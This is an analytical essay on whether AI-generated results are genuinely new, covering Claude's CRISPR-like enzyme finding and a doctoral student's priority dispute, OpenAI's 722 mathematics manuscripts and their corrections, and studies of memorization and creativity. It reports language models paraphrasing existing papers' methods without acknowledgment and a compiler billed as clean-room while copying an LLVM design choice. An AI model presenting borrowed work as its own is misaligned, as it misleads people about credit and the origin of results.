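Anthropic asked Claude to search public databases of DNA sequences for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents, copies of Claude that could plan and carry out steps by themselves, worked for 21 hours. They examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, listed about 3,500 candidates and selected 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists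 turned into a gene-editing tool.

The reverse transcriptase was not new. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, explains that researchers had already found it in a large virus that infects bacteria. The claimed novelty is the arrangement around it, which consists of the repeats and a second protein of unknown function. Anthropic found in laboratory experiments that the repeats produce a series of short RNAs, as CRISPR repeats do, but nobody knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results did not demonstrate gene editing.

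The agent searched the literature before it reported the pattern, but it could not find Mario Rodríguez Mestre's unpublished doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. Days after the announcement, Mestre said that his work described the same viral signatures and called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He had shared drafts of his dissertation and related analyses with Claude through a private account.

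In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre considers two explanations. Information about his work may have reached the model through training, or the search may have relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. He finds the second more plausible and says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. Anthropic did not respond to the reporters' request for comment. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre said his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

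A third explanation is that the agents found the pattern independently. The sequences were public, and research groups often reach the same result at about the same time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

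If Mestre's account is accurate, the finding was not historically new, even though Anthropic published it first. Only Anthropic has the evidence to tell whether it was new to Claude. The company could check whether the model's training data included conversations from Mestre's account or anything that quotes them. It could also ask the model about the enzyme without giving it access to any database, and repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre shared his drafts. If that older model found the same pattern, his drafts would not be needed to explain the finding.

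Such checks would not settle how much the people contributed. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, however, considers it a real shift that the agents received a broad direction and had to judge for themselves what was interesting. The discovery came from searching existing data at a scale that people find tedious, which Finkelstein contrasts with an imaginative breakthrough.

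### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about one in eleven. The average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

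The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which computational problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another claim is that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is the stronger statement that all its nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2.

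Corrections began within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated the argument of one paper and affected two related ones. It revised 14 others, changing proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Many of the proofs come with a Lean version, but a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites the website Retraction Watch. Three of 722 papers is a small share, but it reflects only one day of checking, mostly by OpenAI itself.

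Those first corrections mostly concern whether the results are right. Checking whether they are new requires a separate search for each of the 372 groups, by people who know the relevant specialty. Poor writing makes this search harder, because people have to understand an argument to recognize it in an older paper. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

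The company also says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it has not released the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating that claim as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results. A prompt can supply a useful idea, as the adult in Boden's story did by talking about knitting, so outsiders need to see it before they credit the model with the whole result. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the zeta result was one of the exceptions to the company's standard procedure, and that a person edited its text for readability.

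A dispute about an earlier claim shows why the model's inputs matter. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Even a correct proof would not show whether OpenAI used their ideas, just as laboratory experiments cannot settle Mestre's dispute.

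Ideas can also reach a company without anyone taking data. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. A company can learn from such a rumour that an expert considers the problem within reach, and perhaps which approach looks promising. Searching the literature or the training data would not reveal that help.

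### Are machine-written research ideas new?

It is easier to check whether a theorem is new than whether a proposed experiment is, because theorems have precise statements and proposals do not. Two careful studies of proposed experiments seem to contradict each other.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers in language technology each write a proposal on one of seven set topics. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, selecting from thousands of rough ideas. Another 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ones 4.84.

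For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for earlier work resembling 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from existing work, without acknowledging it. The researchers confirmed these cases with the people who wrote the source papers. Only a small fraction of the remaining documents appeared completely novel, and automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the copied ideas.

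The first study asked experts to score ideas for novelty, and the second asked them to look for sources. Reviewers who score an idea compare it mainly with what they remember, while people looking for a source compare it with everything a search can find. A model can take an idea from a paper the reviewer does not know, so its proposals may seem fresher than those of a colleague, who draws on literature the reviewer also knows. In Franceschelli and Musolesi's terms, the first study mainly measured novelty to the beholder, and the second came closer to measuring historical novelty.

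The matching rules differed too. Gupta and Pruthi's experts could match two methods even if the wording and the application had changed, and a plagiarism detector would probably miss such matches. The 24% is also uncertain, since with 50 documents the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%. The figure does not show that models borrow more than people, because that would require experts to search equally hard for the sources of human proposals.

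The human proposals in the earlier study may not have been people's best ideas either, since participants had set topics and a deadline. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out one of the proposals. When experts reviewed the finished projects, scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, on novelty as well as other qualities. Flaws and overlaps with existing work that are easy to miss in a short proposal seem to show up once someone carries it out.

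### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can avoid having to prove that a result is new to the world by testing a model on an old result that is new to it. They train the model only on text from before a given year and check whether it can reach a discovery made after that year. No model has passed the ambitious version proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which a model trained on text up to 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

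The best-established results come from a much simpler kind of model. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained a program on about 3.3 million scientific abstracts to give each word an embedding based on the words around it. They then ranked materials by how close their embeddings were to the one for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity.

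They tested the method on past discoveries by training separate versions, each on abstracts published up to a different year. A material among a version's top 50 predictions was on average eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to appear in a thermoelectric study within the next five years. The program had picked up connections in the literature that no one had yet stated, as Swanson had done by hand. But it predicted which materials people would study, and scientists reading the same abstracts were likely to follow the same hints.

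*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a conversational model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. The researchers gave it a few example programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991, and asked it to write others. It solved a few of the problems, mostly with one-line programs or small changes to an example. When the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The answer was correct, in a language absent from the training text, but it was very close to the code in the prompt.

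Such tests depend on a clean cutoff, but old text is hard to date. A library may list a modern edition under the book's original year even though it has a new introduction, and a scanned newspaper may include notes added later. Text about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, leaked into the training data of an early version of talkie. A leak like this can spoil a test of rediscovery, just as one forgotten paper can defeat a claim to priority.

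A question can also contain part of the answer. Someone who asks a model trained on text up to 1911 whether gravity and acceleration might be locally the same has already supplied an idea that Einstein needed years to develop into a theory. A fair prompt would have to be one a physicist of 1911 could have written, such as a list of observations that troubled astronomers at the time. The model would then have to choose which of them mattered.

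## Do "creative" and "parroting" apply the same standard?

A model trained on text up to 1911 that arrived at general relativity would have produced a new idea by any measure of its output. Some critics would still call it a parrot, because they object to how a language model produces text. "Creative" and "parroting" contradict each other only if both sides are judging the same thing, and often one side is judging the output and the other the process.

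### What the parrot claim is about

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning".

Bender and colleagues start from the idea that language pairs form with meaning. Bender (2024) defines form as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the speech organs, and meaning as a relationship between linguistic form and something outside language. A model trained on text receives only form. When people talk, they want to convey something and keep track of what their listener knows. Training on text involves no listener, so Bender and colleagues conclude that a model's output cannot rest on an intention to communicate, or on any model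 of the world or of the reader's mind. Readers find the output coherent anyway because they treat any fluent text as somebody's attempt to communicate. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that English speakers take in well-formed English and apply meaning to it.

Researchers can test the claim that a model stitches together sequences from its training text, but the answer depends on how long the sequences are. If they are one or two words long, everyone who writes English does this too. If they are ten tokens long, the claim is mostly false, since 93% of the ten-token sequences that Pythia-12B wrote under ordinary sampling were absent from its training text.

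The claim about meaning matters more, and new wording doesn't refute it. A text made of old pieces is normally new as a whole, so Bender and colleagues can accept every finding on surface novelty and still call the model a parrot.

The premise that models train only on linguistic form was more accurate for the text-only models of 2021 than it is now. Many later models also train on captioned images, and a caption connects words to something outside language, as Bender's definition of meaning requires. A critic could answer that the model receives images, like text, only as numbers.

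Bender and colleagues suggest distinguishing communicative intent from mere steering of a model's output by asking whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the text. By that test, OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts come closer to real communication than most chatbot output, because the company withdrew three of them over an error. However, accountability for a proof does not affect whether the proof is new.

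### Recombination inside a vast distribution

Jeremy Howard co-developed ULMFiT, an early method of adapting a pretrained language model to new tasks. In a March 2026 interview, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding*, he said models are quite good at the kind of creativity that combines remembered things in interesting ways. He denied that they can move outside the training distribution, but added that the distribution is so big, and there are so many ways to interpolate within it, that nobody really knows yet where the limits are.

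Howard compares a language model to a curve fitted to a set of points. Outside the range of the points, the curve shoots off in wild directions, and he thinks a model does the same in many dimensions. He reports that several times a day in his research, a model goes from very clever to "worse than stupid", which he takes as a sign that he has left the training distribution.

Howard's most specific evidence concerns a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Anthropic had Claude write one in the programming language Rust, and Howard recalled the company describing it as a clean-room implementation, meaning its makers had no access to existing compilers' code. He objected that the training data contained many copies of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework by Chris Lattner. According to Howard, the new compiler repeats an LLVM design choice that Lattner now considers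 a mistake and that nobody else had made.

A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared success, because independent engineers often reach the same good solution but rarely the same odd one. The shared mistake shows that Claude drew on LLVM for at least that part of the compiler, but not that the whole compiler is a translation. The presence of LLVM in the training data is enough to rule out the clean-room description. The interviewer, Tim Scarfe, pointed out that Claude could also run tests on its code and correct it, which gave it information about the problem that didn't have to come from the training data. Howard thought Claude didn't need the tests, since it already knew software that passed them.

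The weak point in Howard's view is its matching rule, which counts any combination of known things as old. In *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, an online discussion of the interview, one participant asks what would still lie outside a distribution that includes everything anyone has written and every recombination of it, however abstract. After a failure, a user can always say that the model must have left the distribution, but that explains nothing unless the same account also predicts failures.

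The same participant has a rival explanation, that models fail mostly because they lack context. He finds that Claude comes close to his own level, or exceeds it, as he tells it more about the problem, the dead ends he has tried and why they failed. If he is right, a long briefing should fix many of the failures Howard describes, whereas on Howard's account it should help much less unless it supplies the missing idea.

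Howard extends his view to the Erdős problems. He says, based on conversations with mathematicians, that the ones models solve can be answered by combining closely related published work. He said this two months before OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which is a harder case for his view than the problems he had in mind.

### What the defenders point to

Defenders of the models usually answer with outputs that nobody had written before. New results are better examples than new sentences, because neither Bender nor Howard denies that models write new sentences. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, describe how GPT-5.2 derived a formula in theoretical physics by simplifying a series of expressions, spotting a pattern in them and proposing a general rule. Another version of the model reached the same formula and wrote a formal proof. If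 nobody had derived the formula before, the training data cannot have contained it, whatever steps the model took to find it.

These claims differ in every one of the choices behind the word "new".

| Claim | Unit judged | Reference body | What counts as the same | Product or process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models are parrots (Bender and colleagues) | Sequences of words | The training text | Any sequence seen in training, of unstated length | Process |
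| Models only recombine (Howard) | An idea or a design | The training distribution and everything between its examples | Anything reachable by combining known things | Product, with a theory of the process |
| Models write new text | A string of words | The training text | Identical wording | Product |
| Models find new results | A theorem, formula or finding | The human record | An equivalent statement | Product |

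Claude's C compiler shows that the claims need not conflict. The wording of its Rust code is presumably new, but part of its design is old, and C compilers have existed for decades. None of this shows whether Claude meant anything by the code.

### Would the model have managed without the source?

An output alone often does not show what process produced it. Sarkar (2023), in *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of sorting programs. Every correct program returns the same list for a given input, but quicksort and mergesort take different steps to produce it.

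To find out whether a model is copying, researchers can ask what it would have done if a particular text had been missing from its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this question into a number. The counterfactual memorization of a text *x* is

> mem(*x*) = (expected accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x*) − (expected accuracy on *x* of models trained without *x*)

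Accuracy here is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct, given the actual text before each one. Suppose that models trained with a limerick predict 90% of its tokens correctly, and models trained without it predict 20%. The limerick's score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the models can predict it mainly because they trained on it. If the figures for a routine weather report are 90% and 85%, its score is 0.05, and the models would have predicted it almost as well without training on it.

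Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, using a random quarter of about two million documents for each model. Roughly 100 models had therefore been trained on any given document and 300 had not, so the team could score each document without retraining. In the news collection, an announcement in capital letters scored 0.65 and a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Two stock-option notices that differed in little more than the company and the figures scored about 0.036 each. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not predict them.

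A low score does not prove that a model generalizes. Models trained without a particular weather report may predict it well because they have learned how such reports go, or because a hundred near-copies remain in the training text. Removing one copy of the Boat Race sequence from the training text of RAVEN's Wikipedia models would probably change very little, so its score would be near zero, even though all of those models repeated it. To test for copying, researchers would have to withhold all the near-copies. To test whether an idea is the model's own, they would have to withhold every text that expresses it, and so decide how similar two expressions must be to count as the same idea.

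Zhang and colleagues extend the measure to counterfactual influence, the change that one training document makes to a model's predictions on a different text, including text that a model has generated. This could test whether Claude would still have made LLVM's odd design choice if it had been trained without LLVM and its descendants. But the test requires training many models, which is practical for models with about 112 million parameters but not for models thousands of times larger. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the same definition, and its title suggests a search for a method that needs less computation.

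### Answers or procedures?

Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate the effect of a document without retraining. Suppose that one document counted slightly more in training. The model's parameters would settle in a slightly different place, and calculus gives an estimate of how this shift would change the model's answer to a question:

> influence of document *x* on an answer = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*x*)

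Here ∇*L*(*x*) is the slope of the model's prediction error on the document, and *H* describes how the error on the whole training set curves around the current parameters. Together they give the shift in the parameters, and ∇*f* converts that shift into a change in the log-probability of the answer. A score of 1 means the document raises this log-probability by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable.

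Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope between two points and solving linear equations.

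The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, although the team had chosen the questions so that each model got half of them wrong. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared among those 500, even when it occurred elsewhere in the five million documents.

The influential documents for mathematics mostly showed how to do similar problems. A page with a formula or code for computing slopes helps in finding the slope between (2, 3) and (5, 15), which is 12/3 = 4, but a page that only contains the number 4 does not. A document that influenced one slope question therefore tended to influence others with different numbers. This pattern held in three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for the factual questions. Individual documents also mattered less for mathematics,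 relative to the amount of information in the answer.

These scores are estimates. The method treats the model's layers as independent and considers only some of its parameters, and the five million documents are a sample of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues tested the scores on a smaller scale by removing the most influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and retraining it. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

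The study is good evidence against the idea that models answer such questions by looking up stored answers. It doesn't count against Howard's view, because a model that learned the slope formula from web pages and applied it to new numbers has used an old method. Whether the model did anything new depends on whether we judge the answer or the method. The study also shows little about how a model finds a new proof, because the tasks were so easy that at least one of the models already solved 80% of them.

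Later work approached the question by choosing what models learn from. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on sequences generated by explicit algorithms improves particular algorithmic reasoning skills, depending on the type of sequence. The result supports the view that models can learn procedures as well as facts from their training data, although the paper does not trace any output to its sources.

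### Creative products and creative agents

Franceschelli and Musolesi try to reconcile the two camps by distinguishing two senses of "creative". Functionalist creativity concerns what an observer can see in the output, which must be new, surprising and valuable. Ontological creativity concerns the process, the work's surroundings and the person who makes it. Nature is creative only in the functionalist sense, since it produces beautiful shells and leaves without an agent.

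They accept that AI agents have functionalist creativity of the combinational and exploratory kinds. They also accept that agents have overcome two older limitations, because an agent can check its own work before returning it and respond to a changing environment. Their earlier paper listed the lack of such self-checking among the shortcomings of language models.

Franceschelli and Musolesi find three gaps in agents' ontological creativity, which they trace to a lack of consciousness. Agents have no interest of their own in a task and wait for someone to set it, do not learn permanently from what they do, and lack intentions and a personality.

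Franceschelli and Musolesi still deny agents transformational creativity, arguing that an agent chooses its actions with a model of human language and so stays within what that language already describes. But people described every past change of rules in human language, so a model of that language does not obviously exclude the next one. They also allow an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns, and many current models are trained on whether an answer is correct, which does not reward resemblance to human writing. They concede that a test for transformational creativity may be impossible to design, and they would look for signs such as an unprecedented artistic style or a new kind of geometry.

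### Which people would fail?

Sarkar describes a position that combines several critics' standards. On this view, a sentence that a model repeats is not new, and an old idea that it puts in new words came from the training data. Even if the model produces a novel, surprising and valuable idea, calling it creative would wrongly credit it with beliefs and goals, so no output could count as creative. Sarkar considers these views valid but only a few among many, and he gives examples from art that they handle badly.

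Applying each standard to people gives very different results.

| Standard | People who would fail | People who would pass |
|---|---|---|
| New wording over long stretches | Someone reciting a poem | Nearly everyone, including the writer of a dull email |
| Not taken from any source | Shakespeare, for the plot of *Macbeth* | Shakespeare, for most of its lines |
| Beyond any combination of known ideas | Most novelists and mathematicians | Very few, perhaps nobody |
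| Changing the rules of a field | Nearly everyone, including many great artists | Kekulé, with the benzene ring |
| Working from interest and intention | A copywriter who hates the job | A child who happily traces a drawing |

Mathematicians do worst on Howard's standard. A participant in the online discussion points out that several groups often solve a long-standing problem at almost the same time, and suggests this is because a hard problem takes three to five separate ideas and becomes much easier once the last of them is public. If most discoveries happen this way, people also work mainly by recombining, and "it only recombines" cannot distinguish models from researchers. Howard might accept this, since he praised recombination as a good way to be creative.

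Sarkar's examples show the opposite problem, creative work without a new product. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, Pierre Menard writes chapters identical to parts of *Don Quixote* without copying them, and the narrator finds them far richer because Menard wrote them centuries later. Duchamp's *Fountain* was an ordinary urinal until he signed it and submitted it to an exhibition. Both works would score zero on a test of surface novelty, and a purely functionalist judge who saw only the objects would have little reason to call them creative.

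The ontological standard also excludes some people. Someone who can no longer form new memories does not learn permanently from what they do, but could still write a good poem. Few people would call the poem uncreative because of the writer's memory loss.

### Is there a double standard?

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that researchers often judge models with an anthropocentric bias, and they describe two forms of it. The first is blaming a model's failure on a lack of ability when something incidental got in the way. The dispute over letter-string puzzles may be an example, since GPT-4 did much better when it could count by running code. The second is dismissing a successful method as not genuine because people do not use it. Someone who calls a model's proof "mere pattern matching" without knowing how mathematicians found their proofs of similar theorems may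 be making this mistake.

The usual reply is that models have read far more than people. Someone who reads and hears 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, and the OLMo-2 corpus is roughly 14,000 times as large. This comparison leaves out what people learn from sight and touch, but most of the borrowed ideas would come from text.

This reply can justify treating the same output differently without changing the standard. Suppose that an idea exists somewhere on the web, and that a person or a model has just produced it. Let *s* be the chance that they had met the idea before, *c* the chance that they would repeat it if they had, and *i* the chance that they would invent it if they had not. Then

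> chance that they invented it = (1 − *s*)*i* / ((1 − *s*)*i* + *sc*)

Suppose that *i* is 2% and *c* is 50% for both the person and the model, but there is a 1% chance that the person had already come across the idea and a 90% chance that the model had. The chance that the person invented it is then about 80%, compared with about 0.4% for the model. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why a teacher may reasonably be impressed by a student's remark and not by the same remark from a chatbot.

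The argument fails for a result that nobody had recorded, because then *s* is zero for both and neither can have copied it. How much a model has read is therefore a good reason to doubt its psychological novelty, but no reason to deny historical novelty. Reading more does make it easier to find a new combination of old ideas, but we don't deny a scholar credit for a discovery because she has read more than her rivals.

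By Chollet's definition of intelligence, a person who can learn from a fraction of the text a model needs is more intelligent than the model, but that does not mean the person's ideas are newer.

### What would change anyone's mind?

Some of these disagreements disappear once both sides state what they are comparing. Someone who says models repeat their training data may be talking about methods, while someone who says models write things nobody has written may be talking about sentences, and both can be right. Howard could agree with an enthusiast that a solution to an Erdős problem is historically new, and the enthusiast could agree that the proof joins two known lemmas.

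They could still disagree about how far recombination reaches. Howard's view would be easier to test if he listed, in advance, tasks he considers outside the distribution. If models that had not since trained on similar tasks succeeded at most of them, that would count heavily against him. Defenders should become less confident if models keep failing even with full context and good tools while people with the same information succeed. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this design, and GPT-6 Astra's results on it favour the defenders, though the games test learning the rules of small worlds, not designing something new.

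The best evidence of whether a particular impressive output is new would come from removing its likely sources from the training data and training the model again. If a model retrained without three particular papers no longer produced an unusual proof idea, its defenders would have to admit that the idea came from those papers. If it still produced the idea without any closely related sources, the charge of copying would be hard to maintain. Only developers could run this experiment on the strongest models, because outsiders have neither the training data nor the computing power.

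None of this would settle the dispute over meaning and intention. Bender and colleagues hold that readers supply the coherence of a model's text, so more impressive text cannot persuade them. They also deny that a language model has any model of the world. This denial would become difficult to defend if researchers found that a language model keeps an internal record of the situation it is describing, and that altering this record changes its text to match. No comparable evidence exists for intention. Franceschelli and Musolesi hold that a state must be at least potentially conscious to count as intentional, and there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines.
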